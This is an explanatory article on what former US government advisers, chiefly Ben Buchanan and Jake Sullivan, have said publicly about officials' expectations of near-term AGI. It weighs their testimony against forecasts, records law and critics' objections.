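# Former officials' accounts of how seriously governments took near-term AGI

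## What these accounts are and what they can show

Since early 2025, former government advisers on national security, science and technology have been talking publicly about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in podcasts, exit interviews, essays and memoirs. AGI means an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do. Much of what they describe is how soon people inside government believed AGI would arrive, and how far that belief shaped what they did. The best-known of these former advisers is Ben Buchanan, the top adviser on AI in Joe Biden's White House. In March 2025, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that AGI was quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show.

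An account, in the strict sense, is what someone says publicly after leaving office about beliefs or decisions inside government. This excludes serving officials, who speak for a policy, and employees of AI companies, who never sat in the meetings. A few of the people giving these accounts were principals, Washington's word for the president, the cabinet members and the heads of agencies (in Britain, the prime minister and the cabinet). Others were staff who wrote the papers that principals read, such as White House advisers, defence officials and intelligence analysts.

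Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones, but there are still things they will not or cannot discuss. The newsletter and podcast Statecraft began as a series of exit interviews with civil servants who were "newly free to speak". In its interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, who had just left a White House post as an adviser on AI, talked at length about how the White House works but declined to go into the questions its personnel office asks recruits. A former official who has read intelligence on another country's AI programme has to withhold much more, because the duty to protect classified information continues after the job ends.

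### AGI, timelines and definitions

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Near-term AGI means AGI, or something close to it, within about five years of the time an official is describing. In an account of a 2022 meeting, for example, it means by about 2027.

Differing definitions of AGI cause more trouble. Klein's summary of the Buchanan episode describes a system that can "beat humans at almost any cognitive task", whereas the common definition requires only that it can do what a human can. Benjamin Larsen, who leads a council on AGI at the World Economic Forum, uses a still looser definition, a system that can perform tasks demanding human-like cognition "in a range of digital settings". He says some systems already meet that standard to some extent, though they may still lack the "general" part. Three officials using these three definitions could agree on exactly what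 machines will be able to do in 2028 and still give different dates for AGI.

Retelling can also change a prediction. Klein's callers told him that AGI was a couple of years away and would come during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, by a writer who once worked for Klein, gives Buchanan's view as "transformative AI" before the end of the decade. That is about a year later. The change from "AGI" to "transformative AI" matters more, since "transformative" usually describes AI's effects on the economy and society, which could appear years after a machine has the abilities. Nobody has been dishonest, but a reader who saw only the paraphrase would attribute a different prediction to Buchanan.

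Some disagreements are about dates rather than definitions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, accepts Buchanan's definition and agrees that AGI will matter a great deal when it comes, but gives it almost no chance of coming within two or three years. One way to identify this kind of disagreement is to see whether two people still disagree when asked, without the word AGI, if a single system will be able to do a specific job by a given year, such as running a company's accounts without supervision.

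A more basic objection concerns the term AGI itself. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a sceptical study of how the industry talks, people have presented AGI as the next big step for language models with little evidence of how large that step has to be. If that is right, any predicted date for AGI has little support, and having held a government post does not give a former official's prediction any more.

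### Five claims that sound like one

When a former official says that "the government took AGI seriously", any of five things may lie behind it. The examples are invented.

- A personal forecast, which is what the speaker expects: "I think we'll have AGI by 2028."
- What close colleagues believed: "Everyone on my corridor thought it was a few years off."
- What principals believed: "The president expected it within his term."
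- A planning assumption, which is a possibility that policy prepares for, whether or not anyone thinks it likely: "We wrote the plan so that it would still work if AGI came in 2027."
- An action taken because of the belief: "We pushed that rule through because we thought AGI was close."

A president can have no view on near-term AGI even when his technology staff discuss it constantly. An official who gives AGI by 2029 a one-in-ten chance may still want a plan for it, much as a health ministry keeps a plan for a pandemic it does not expect this year. An official's statement that "we planned for it" is therefore weak evidence that anyone forecast it. Similarly, we can infer little about whether a government planned for AGI from one adviser's confident forecast.

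They also differ in how well the speaker can know them. Speakers are the best source on their own past forecasts, though their memory of them may have changed. When they describe colleagues' views, they are generalising from the people they happened to work beside. Their claims about what a principal believed are mostly inference unless they were in the room, and even then principals sometimes say things for effect. Government actions such as orders, rules and budget lines are often public, so outsiders need a witness only to explain the reasons for them. Most government decisions have several motives, and a former official may pick the one that now seems most interesting.

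Klein's summary of his episode reports what callers told him and what Buchanan "believes is right on the horizon", which are personal forecasts. But the episode's title, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, attributes the belief to an institution, and the word "knows" implies that the belief is true.

### Why outsiders depend on memory

Historians would normally check these claims against memos, minutes and intelligence assessments. Nearly all of those records from the years in question are classified or confidential, and they will stay closed for a long time.

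In the United States the main law is the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official papers public property. It also covers parts of the president's office such as the National Security Council, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit challenges Justice Department memo that declared presidential records law unconstitutional*. Under the rules in the National Archives' *Laws and Regulations*, members of the public can request records from five years after an administration ends, but a president may invoke up to six restrictions that keep material closed for as long as twelve years. One of the six, according to the National Archives' *Presidential Records*, protects confidential advice between a president and his advisers, or between those advisers. That would cover almost any memo in which one White House official told another when to expect AGI. Secrets can stay closed for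 more than twelve years under exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to federal records.

Requests for Biden's papers can begin on 20 January 2030, according to the Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, although the library may open some records earlier. Advice under a twelve-year restriction could stay closed until January 2037.

People who have the right to request a presidential record may still wait years to get it. Archivists have to process the files, and the former and sitting presidents can both review them for executive privilege before release. *Frequently Asked Questions about Presidential Libraries*, an older guide, reports that archivists usually prepare around five per cent of a president's holdings in the first five years. In January 2026 the National Archives (2026) notified the White House that it intended to open 96 emails from Biden's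 time as vice-president, which had ended nine years earlier.

Trump's term ends in January 2029. By then people will know whether Buchanan's forecast came true, but no one will have the right to request the White House papers behind it until a year later.

The papers of the second Trump administration may never open on this timetable. In spring 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded that the Records Act is unconstitutional and that the president need not comply. IBTimes UK's *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?* reports that in May Judge John Bates found the law "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House offices, including the National Security Council but not Trump himself, to follow it. The administration appealed. It holds that papers created in the White House "belong to Donald Trump",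 in the words of KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). The appeal judges sharply questioned the government's lawyer on 16 October, according to Foretek's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (2026). If the law survives, the five-year wait runs from the end of the current term, so the papers would open in early 2034 at the soonest. If it is struck down, a former president could keep the papers closed for as long as he likes, and accounts from people like Ball might be most of what historians get.

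Anyone can request files from ordinary departments under the Freedom of Information Act without a five-year wait, but nine exemptions apply, and advice to the president is especially hard to obtain. In November 2026 the Justice Department refused to release any of its memo on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. It cited presidential communications privilege, which courts have treated as harder to overcome than other privileges, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

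Britain is slower still. Under the 20-year rule, described in The National Archives' *The public records system*, departments select the records worth keeping and transfer them to the archive by the time they are 20 years old. An Act of 2010 shortened the period from 30 years, and departments transferred two years' worth of files each year between 2013 and 2022 to catch up. Most files are open when they arrive, but some are closed, for instance because release could damage national security or international relations. A department can also get permission to hold a file back, usually for up to ten years at a time. A note to a minister about AGI written in 2023 is therefore due in the archive by 2043. Anyone may ask the department for it sooner under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, subject to the exemptions.

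The available evidence consists of the officials' accounts and any dated records of what they said or wrote at the time. Checking the accounts against those records matters because three things can distort this kind of testimony. The first is hindsight bias: once people know an outcome, they tend to remember having expected it more than they did. The second is self-justification, or describing the past in a way that makes one's own decisions look right. The third is selection effects, because those who speak, or whom hosts invite, differ from those who stay silent. A statement against interest, an admission that makes the speaker look worse, deserves more credit than usual.

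The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how much one account should move a listener. It is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a former adviser would say "the president expected AGI soon" with probability 0.8 if it were true, and 0.4 if it were false, because saying so makes the adviser's own work sound important. (These numbers are also invented.) The ratio is 2, so a listener who started at even odds should move to two to one. The account is useful evidence, but it falls well short of confirmation.

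### Where the witnesses stood

Two White House bodies appear throughout the American accounts. The National Security Council (NSC) and its staff coordinate security policy across the government. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology, but Ball says it has no formal power and controls no budget. Advice usually starts as a staff draft, goes to departments and lawyers for comment, and reaches the president through a senior aide.

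A former official's job title is a poor guide to how much they saw of the government's thinking on AGI. Ball told Statecraft that below the top rank nobody in the White House cared about titles, and that what counted was who was in the room. Offices also gain and lose influence. He describes OSTP as traditionally the NSC's "little brother", but after Marco Rubio reorganised the NSC in late May 2025, anything vaguely related to AI went by default to Ball at OSTP. He also said the White House chief of staff looked only about ten days ahead, so staff below that level could hold strong views about a technology several years away and never get much of a hearing from their superiors.

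The main American witnesses worked at quite different distances from the president.

| Witness | Post | In office | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser | January 2021 to January 2025 | Advised Biden directly and led the NSC staff |
| Ben Buchanan | Top White House adviser on AI | In the Biden White House from 2021 to January 2025, in several posts | White House staff |
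| Michael Horowitz | Deputy assistant secretary of defense | Biden administration, from 2022 | Defense Department, several levels below the secretary |
| Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology, OSTP | A few months in spring and summer 2025 | Worked under OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios |

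## Ben Buchanan's claim that AGI was likely within a presidential term

Ben Buchanan made his forecast on 4 March 2025, six weeks after the Biden administration left office. He had approached Klein. According to Understanding AI, he had been urging journalists, policymakers and almost anyone else to take the possibility of transformative AI more seriously. Klein said on air that many people from the Biden administration had called to tell him about their great work, but Buchanan seemed to want to warn people.

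### Klein's two to three years and Buchanan's four

The estimate that AGI would arrive within two to three years came from Klein, though listeners could easily attribute it to Buchanan. In his introduction to the episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Klein said that people from AI labs and government who called him used to think AGI might take five to fifteen years and now expected it "inside of two to three years". He said he thought they were right. By AGI he meant a machine that can do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, and do it better than most people.

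Buchanan told Klein that he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems". He said he disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit those systems in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". When Klein asked what the systems would be able to do, Buchanan gave the usual definition of AGI and said, "I don't know that we'll quite see that" in the next four years or so. He did expect "something like that", with remarkable breadth and, in some cases, better-than-human ability in more or less any discipline. Klein suggested systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Buchanan agreed, then softened this to "key parts" of those jobs. The quotations come from a machine transcript of the audio, which may get small words wrong.

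Buchanan said that AGI was quite likely by January 2029, but a few sentences later he said that AGI as people usually define it might not arrive by about March 2029. Both statements can be true only if he used the term more loosely the first time. He stood behind the looser forecast, which will be hard to score because it is unclear how much of a job counts as a "key part". Klein told Buchanan that Deep Research, a new OpenAI product, had taken minutes to write a report at least as good as the median report Klein's teams could produce in days. On a generous reading, some of what Buchanan predicted had therefore already happened by the time he spoke.

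### Trend lines and warnings from the labs

One of Buchanan's two grounds for his forecast was what he had seen in the White House, "trend lines that looked very clear". He offered this as an answer to people who think AGI is corporate hype, since he was "decidedly not in a corporate position" when he saw the trends.

He never said which trends he meant. Elsewhere in the conversation he mentioned scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power. If those were the trends, people outside government could see them too, because researchers publish them. His most detailed example of White House monitoring also concerned public events. He said his colleagues had watched the Chinese company DeepSeek since about November 2023, when it released its first coding model. He also said the panic over its R1 model in January 2025 was unwarranted,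 because R1 merely extended a system from the month before. He may have seen secret material that he couldn't mention. But nothing he said on the programme points to evidence about AGI that only the government had, though Klein had invited him partly because he had been at the "nerve center" of policymaking.

Buchanan also based his claim on what the AI companies told him. When Klein asked what the labs had wanted from the White House, Buchanan said they made few specific requests, apart from a lot more energy for data centres in the United States. He said they mostly warned that AI was coming "much sooner than you think" and that the government should get ready.

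This makes Buchanan a less independent witness than Klein suggested. Klein rightly pointed out that no AI lab was paying him, which bears on his motives, but some of his information still came from the labs. Buchanan gave the reason when he said that AI is the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Defense Department essentially did not fund, so the government does not automatically understand it as it did nuclear weapons or the early internet. If a lab's chief executive and Buchanan make the same forecast, Buchanan's adds only a little evidence.

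If the labs kept telling people in government that AI would come much sooner than they thought, the labs presumably believed other officials expected it later.

### What kind of claim each statement is

Buchanan's statements fall under all five kinds of claim, though some only loosely.

| What Buchanan said | Kind of claim | How well he could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that the term AGI will fit are quite likely during Trump's presidency | Personal forecast | Very well, for March 2025. He did not say when he first thought so |
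| In the White House, "we were tracking" how fast AI was improving | Colleagues' beliefs | Fairly well, but he named no colleagues and no dates |
| Biden said the government could not move at its typical pace on AI | A principal's belief | Well, since Biden also said it publicly. It concerns urgency and gives no timeline |
| The administration was laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left | Planning assumption | Well, though he was describing it after the election |
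| It imposed chip controls early to buy time, and set up an AI Safety Institute | Action taken because of the belief | The actions are public. The motives depend largely on his word |

In more than an hour, Buchanan did not say when Biden, Jake Sullivan or any member of the cabinet expected AGI. He said that he and others had talked to Biden about how safety standards helped the early railroads, and that Biden thought a lot about AI making workplaces dehumanising. Biden could have had that discussion and that concern even if he believed AGI was thirty years away or had not thought about it at all.

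Buchanan's account of the planning is hard to reconcile with the dates. He said the administration was preparing for something "that was not going to arrive during our time in office", and leaving it for the next team. But until July 2024 Biden was running for a second term, which would have ended in January 2029, when Trump's will. An official who believed in 2023 that AGI was likely by 2028 would have expected to deal with it himself if Biden won. Perhaps Buchanan meant only the first term. Perhaps his forecast in 2023 was for a later date than his forecast in 2025, or perhaps the lost election has affected how he describes the plan. A 2023 memo that gave an expected date for AGI would help to settle this, but nobody outside government has one.

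### "Things get a little hazy"

Klein's main objection was that the policies did not match the belief. He said people tell him that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history will arrive in two to three years, but when he asks what to do about it, "things get a little hazy". He noted that almost everything the Biden administration had asked of the labs was voluntary. The exception was a rule that the top few companies share the results of their safety tests. Buchanan said some chief executives estimated that complying took one employee one day.

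Klein pressed Buchanan hardest on jobs. He asked what plans the White House had made for the many 19-year-olds studying marketing, a field in which he thought AI could already do much of the work. Buchanan said officials had consulted economists in 2023 and 2024, knowing the problem would not arrive in those years. They thought any serious response needed Congress, which was "not in the cards", so the work was "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises, and asked whether anyone had even had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write a brief of options. Buchanan said they definitely had not, because the government still had to sort out its own use of AI. Klein called that "slightly damning". Marcus thought this was the low point of the episode, since using a language model for confidential memos is presumably a security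 risk.

Buchanan's defence was that it was "entirely intellectually consistent" to expect transformative AI soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He described export controls on chips as an exception, a "robustly good thing" that the administration could do early. Beyond those controls, the administration tried to build institutions that its successors could use.

Buchanan is right that the position is consistent, but his list of actions is weak evidence of what the government believed. Restricting chip sales, setting up a voluntary testing institute and speeding up permits for power plants would all have made sense even at a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2029. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he later called the chip controls long overdue "independent of AGI considerations".

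A plan for mass unemployment would have been better evidence, because few governments would write one for a remote possibility. Buchanan admitted that his colleagues had no such plan. Because this admission makes the administration look worse, it is probably the most reliable thing he said about it. Klein's objection is therefore evidence against the strongest reading of his own title, that people at the top of government were confident AGI was coming and acted on it.

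The AI Now Institute cites the interview in arguing that the government, under both Biden and Trump, backed American AI firms in a race to AGI. It also argues that talk of the race gives officials an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes. On this view, the belief that AGI was near did shape policy, because it led the government to give the companies what they needed.

### Marc Andreessen's meetings in May 2024

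Klein also played a clip of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom he described as a top Trump adviser, giving a very different account of the Biden White House's plans. His words closely match his January 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, which Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* excerpts at length. Andreessen said that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met "very senior people in the White House" in May 2024. According to him, the officials said that AI would belong to two or three large companies, which the government would directly regulate and control, and that there would be no start-ups. The investors objected that nobody could ban open-source AI because it is just maths and code. Andreessen said the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do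 the same for maths or AI.

If Andreessen's account is accurate, some senior officials were planning for AI to become as dangerous as nuclear weapons. It is unclear from his account when they expected this to happen, since in his published retellings he quotes them on control and secrecy but never on a date for AGI.

Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once, and that Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competitiveness. He did not say whether this was the May 2024 meeting, and he did not flatly deny the quoted words. He pointed to the Biden administration's record. The 2023 executive order on AI had a lengthy section on competition, and government purchasing guidance told agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors. Around July 2024 the administration published a report on open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to run and modify. The report found no evidence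 yet that justified restricting them.

Some of this record predates the argument with Andreessen. In January 2024 the White House (2024) published a summary of a listening session on competition and AI, attended by staff from the NSC, OSTP, the Justice Department and several other bodies. In it, the administration committed to "a whole-of-government approach to promote competition". This can't refute Andreessen, because officials do not always say in private what they publish. The open-weights report is harder to reconcile with his story. If the administration had already decided to end the free release of AI code, it had an obvious opportunity to say so two months later, but it did the opposite.

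Andreessen's story also changes between tellings. Fortune (2024) reports that in a July 2024 podcast he called his quotation of the remark about physics "verbatim", but the wording is longer and more menacing than in the version he gave Douthat. In the same report, he accuses the White House of creating an "OPEC of AI", which is his own reading of the executive order. By November, he was attributing the plan to the officials themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan, "They said don't even start startups". In another 2024 telling, which MRC Free Speech America (2026) revived during the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, the officials spoke more mildly of "two or three big companies working closely with the government".

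The reason Andreessen gave for backing Trump also changed. In July he told listeners that a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains was "sort of the final straw". In November, when Rogan asked him what a person does after a meeting like that, he said you go and endorse Donald Trump.

Horowitz, who was on the same trip, gave a milder account. He complained in 2024 that people in the White House thought they knew that start-ups would not matter and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models", according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. That is a prediction about the market rather than a plan to close it. Buchanan partly agrees. He told Klein that scaling laws push the industry towards big companies, but that the administration had been pushing the other way. It seems likely that officials told the two investors that only a few firms would be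 able to afford the most powerful models and that the government would have to regulate those firms, and that Andreessen took this as a decision to create a cartel. This is a guess that the officials in the room could correct.

Andreessen's charge also raises the question of whether the big labs wanted such protection. Neither Buchanan nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a neutral witness on this. Buchanan said the labs did not know the rule on sharing safety tests was coming and were not all thrilled when it arrived. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports that Altman has said he wants regulation only for "new and untested" activities at the frontier.

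### Critics who said the government did not know

Some listeners took Klein's objection further and concluded that the government did not believe in AGI at all. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong named after the episode, one commenter wrote that "The government hasn't a clue" and argued that a government that really believed the labs would nationalise them or ban their work. The commenter doubted that AGI was close, but thought that even a ten per cent chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify drastic action.

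Weak policy is some evidence that a government doesn't strongly believe in a danger, but it is far from proof, because governments often accept that a danger is real and still do very little about it. Others in the discussion made better points. One thought "the government" was too large and diffuse to know anything more complicated than a few headlines, although some teams inside it might understand AI very well. Another noted that Buchanan was describing the previous administration, and that the new one had deliberately broken with what came before. If so, the government may have lost whatever Biden's advisers knew when they left. The person who posted the link later edited its title to clarify that they did not necessarily endorse it.

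Marcus objected on different grounds, that AGI is not close. He listed abilities that he thought AGI needs and current models lack, such as reliably applying an abstract rule to unfamiliar cases and keeping track of facts about individuals without inventing them. He had made the same list for a 2001 book. He believes AI companies need people to think AGI is close in order to justify their valuations, and that they have fooled many officials who are not technical experts. Yet he had no doubt that the idea had reached senior people. He wrote that Britain and the United States had both set up research centres largely on the premise that AGI might be near, and that it was "absolutely absurd" to pretend otherwise. His testimony that governments took the idea seriously is more credible because he thinks it is wrong and would prefer that they did not believe it.

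Marcus misread one passage in Buchanan's favour. He praised Buchanan's call for "intellectual humility", which he took as doubt about when AGI would come. Klein emailed him to suggest that Buchanan was more uncertain about what to do than about timing, and Marcus conceded that Klein might be right. The machine transcript supports Klein, because the sentence that Marcus replaced with an ellipsis is about needing to understand a policy before adopting it.

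In *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf was suspicious of Klein's sources. He wrote that insiders tend to be believers and that their careers reward optimism. He also found it too convenient that a technology able to rescue everyone was expected just as American institutions were falling apart. This criticism fits lab employees better than Buchanan, who promised no rescue and voiced concerns about surveillance and lost jobs. But it applies to him indirectly, because he had spent years listening to the labs.

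Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, asked why policymakers act as though it were. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint on LessWrong. The disagreement is partly about which policies to count. Chip controls and data centres suggest a government racing towards AGI, but there is almost nothing in the way of an unemployment plan or a ban.

### Where the forecast stands in late 2026

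Buchanan's forecast has a little over two years left. AI has become much more capable since he made it. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an internal version of its Astra model had produced leaps on ten major open mathematical problems, in fields such as coding theory and lattice cryptography, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Astra is also the first model OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Both claims are OpenAI's assessments of its own model.

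If these results hold up, they largely establish one half of what Buchanan described, systems that in some cases exceed human ability. They are weaker evidence of breadth. Answers in mathematics and hacking are often easy to check, and a model can be superb at both and still be unreliable at managing a project or negotiating a contract.

The results are awkward for Marcus, who wrote in March 2025 that AI would not replace the best scientists within a few years and cited reviewers who saw no "signs of originality" in current systems. But his forecast of almost no chance of AGI within two to three years runs until March 2028 and could still prove right, as could Buchanan's. If machines do most of a junior analyst's work by January 2029 but can't be trusted to run the office unsupervised, both men will have a fair claim to have been right.

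When Buchanan spoke, experts disagreed widely about how soon AGI would arrive. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) that April, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all expected AGI or something like it within a couple of years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it was at least five to ten years away. Even five years from that April is more than a year after Trump's term ends, so Buchanan was siding with the group that expected AGI sooner.

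Surveys of AI researchers have produced much later dates. According to an article on Lawfare, a site about national security law, researchers on average expected the chance of full automation of labour to reach fifty per cent in the 2100s. Buchanan was talking about only key parts of some jobs, so full automation is a harder milestone. The researchers also answered before Astra existed.

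## Jake Sullivan and other senior Biden officials

Buchanan specialised in AI, and specialists tend to think their own subject urgent. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also had wars in Ukraine and the Middle East to deal with, so his view is a harder test of how seriously the Biden White House took near-term AGI. He ran no department, but he counts as a principal here because he chaired the meetings at which cabinet members settled security questions.

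### Two warnings in the last week

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, a reporter at a White House briefing asked Sullivan to name the greatest national security threat the next administration would face. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025), he chose the "breathtaking speed" with which AI was going to transform the world over China and Russia, which he said were the easy answers. He said AI would work either for the United States or against it, so the country had to stay ahead and shape the rules.

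A few days later, Sullivan phoned two journalists with a longer version. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 18 January, calls it a "chilling" warning, but Sullivan's own words are calmer than the rest of the article. The most dramatic lines, including the claim that the next few years will determine whether AI leads to catastrophe, are paraphrased. In the direct quotations, Sullivan said that failure could mean the spread of "extremely powerful and lethal weapons", large job losses and "an avalanche of misinformation". He also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer."

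He doesn't use the term AGI or give a date for it in either report. Because he was still in office, these count as records from the time. They show that he thought AI was moving very fast and mattered enormously. But someone could have given the same two warnings while expecting AI to become superb at hacking and propaganda and never to match people at most other things.

### "A distinct possibility"

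About six months later, Sullivan discussed timelines directly in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution released on 9 August 2025. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked Sullivan how "AGI pilled" he was, slang for being convinced that AGI is coming soon.

Sullivan said that people had to take very seriously the possibility of transformative AI "in the next couple of years", and that he had done so as national security adviser. He did not think it was inevitable, or certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. Some very clever people argued that it was coming fast, he said, while others thought several things had to happen first and might take a long time. He therefore thought policy had to treat it as "a distinct possibility".

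Sullivan called AGI a distinct possibility but said it wasn't inevitable. No outcome could prove him wrong, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or has not arrived by 2040. Saying it wasn't inevitable also rules out very little, since a person who put the chance at 90 per cent could say the same. He gave no number, and he treated "AGI or powerful AI or even ASI" (artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability) as roughly the same thing.

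Preparing for an event makes sense whenever its probability, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, is greater than the cost of preparing, so a planner doesn't need a precise probability. As an invented example, if being caught unprepared would cost a hundred times as much as preparing, and preparation would prevent the whole loss, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above one per cent. Sullivan told Labenz that powerful AI would be transformative "across every dimension", and on that view of the stakes even a sceptic about timelines would want a plan.

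Sullivan's advice on the Persian Gulf is an example of policy that is equally sensible whether AGI is three or thirty years away. Labenz worried that somebody might set off runaway self-improvement in AI at a huge data centre in Saudi Arabia, beyond American control. Sullivan agreed "very strongly" that the most advanced training runs should stay in the United States. But he had already argued for keeping most computing power at home for a different reason, which was that a country that had long depended on the Middle East for oil should not come to depend on it for computing. He would sell chips to Gulf states that met security standards, up to a limit.

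Only part of what Sullivan told Labenz concerns his time in government. He used the past tense when he claimed to have taken the possibility very seriously, but he described the planning assumption in the present tense, and he was already a professor at Harvard when he spoke to Labenz.

### Existential questions

Sullivan's priorities give a better idea of what he expected. He told Labenz that he sorted AI's risks and opportunities into security, economics, society and "existential" questions, and concentrated on the first three. He called the fourth, which included both a robot apocalypse and a superintelligent paradise, "too imponderable at the moment". He admitted that he thought in linear, concrete terms and had trouble with ideas such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

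When Labenz said that he took the existential risks more seriously, Sullivan answered that he took them seriously too, but felt less equipped to deal with them than with cyber attacks or job losses. He said that solving those problems first would "build muscles" for the bigger ones. Labenz pointed out that there may be no time to practise on easier problems if one of the labs might set off an intelligence explosion within two or three years.

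Sullivan replied that work on concrete risks would leave the country better prepared even if the extreme scenario was coming. That may be true, but an official who thought AGI more likely than not by 2028 would probably not put the gravest questions last unless he believed nobody could do anything about them, and Sullivan said he didn't believe that. He probably expected AGI later than Buchanan did, or was at least much less confident in his forecast, though he has not said so outright.

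Labenz's question about being AGI pilled also gave Sullivan an easy chance to say that people at the top of government had seen AGI coming. Saying so would have made him look good to the programme's audience, which takes short timelines seriously. He declined, which is some evidence that the confident belief Buchanan described was not the general view among the president's closest advisers.

### The scenario he passed around

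Sullivan's comments on *AI 2027* are perhaps the most misleading detail in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, through no fault of his own. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI that begins to improve itself and rapidly surpasses people. Sullivan said he had read it, "shared it extremely broadly", and called people to ask how right it was. Many technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others found it less so.

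*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, more than two months after Sullivan left the White House, so his enthusiasm for it is not evidence about the government he served. It does show that he was asking about short timelines that spring and summer. Some of what he now says about 2027 may come from his reading since January. The two warnings he gave in his last week in office don't show whether he already held these views, because neither mentions a date for AGI.

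### What reached him in office

Sullivan told Labenz that as national security adviser he met the leaders of all the frontier AI labs, as well as investors, academics, and technologists who doubted the labs' claims. Early in his tenure, demonstrations of AI models impressed him in a way that descriptions had not. In Schneider's interview *Jake Sullivan*, also from 2025, for ChinaTalk, he said that senior people from the labs came in to present their capabilities, where they were heading and what worried them. He liked to have experts with opposing views debate each other so that he could isolate the points on which they disagreed.

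Sullivan also said that officials give too much weight to classified information because it seems more special, when in technology it is the unclassified material "where you really find out what the hell is going on". This fits Buchanan's account, which includes no secret evidence about AGI. The White House's main advantage over outsiders was apparently its access to the labs, though Sullivan met with sceptics, which made him somewhat less dependent on the labs than Buchanan seems to have been.

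Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he now uses AI tools constantly but used them much less in office, even though he worked on AI policy every day. Labenz had heard that White House staff ran research queries on their own computers at home and tried to memorise the results. Sullivan did not confirm that story, but he conceded the general point, blaming legal obstacles, classified systems and a government culture slow to adopt anything. He also said that nobody can lead effectively on AI without being an effective user of it. His admission is easy to believe because it means he fell short of his own standard. It also matches Buchanan's concession that nobody had asked an AI model for a brief on lost jobs.

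Sullivan also had to divide his attention between AI and other issues. When Schneider asked which ones he had decided to drive personally, he named industrial policy, the overlap of technology and national security, China, and relations with allies. Under technology he listed chip export controls, biotechnology, quantum computing and clean energy, but he did not mention AI by name. The omission may mean little, since export controls are largely about AI, but it is odd from someone who believed that machines would soon match people at almost everything.

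His longest document on the subject was the national security memorandum on AI that the White House issued late in the term. He told Labenz that it directed the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments to adopt AI faster, because the country led in building AI but lagged in using it. Agencies that were slow to use existing systems needed this instruction whether or not AGI was near.

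### Numbers for a nuclear war, none for AGI

In the ChinaTalk interview, Sullivan also described a danger that senior officials clearly took seriously. He said that in autumn 2022 the most senior intelligence officials told Biden that if Russian lines in Ukraine collapsed catastrophically, there was a fifty per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons. In response, Sullivan and his colleagues ran exercises in the White House Situation Room, warned Moscow directly about the consequences, and asked China, among others, to weigh in.

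Sullivan has described nothing like this for AGI. When Schneider asked about AI policy, he complained that strategy would differ greatly depending on whether the world was rapidly approaching AGI or progress was slower and uneven, "yet I don't think we sit and work out what our relative confidence is" in each. By "we" he meant the current government and the big AI companies, so this was not quite an admission about his own time in office, but he didn't exempt that period in his answer either. If the Biden NSC had produced a probability for AGI by 2028, this would have been a natural place to hint at it.

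The comparison is a little unfair, because intelligence agencies have studied Russian nuclear doctrine for decades and have no such experience of forecasting AGI. A secret AGI estimate might also exist. Even so, the contrast suggests that principals discussed the possibility of AGI, but nobody turned it into a judgement that required them to act.

### The exercise of 2022

The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, from January 2026, describes a classified exercise that Sullivan organised in the Situation Room in 2022. Officials from several agencies reportedly worked through how an AI arms race between the United States and China might unfold, including trade wars, military conflict and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". If the report is right, senior officials were considering the possibility of AGI unusually early.

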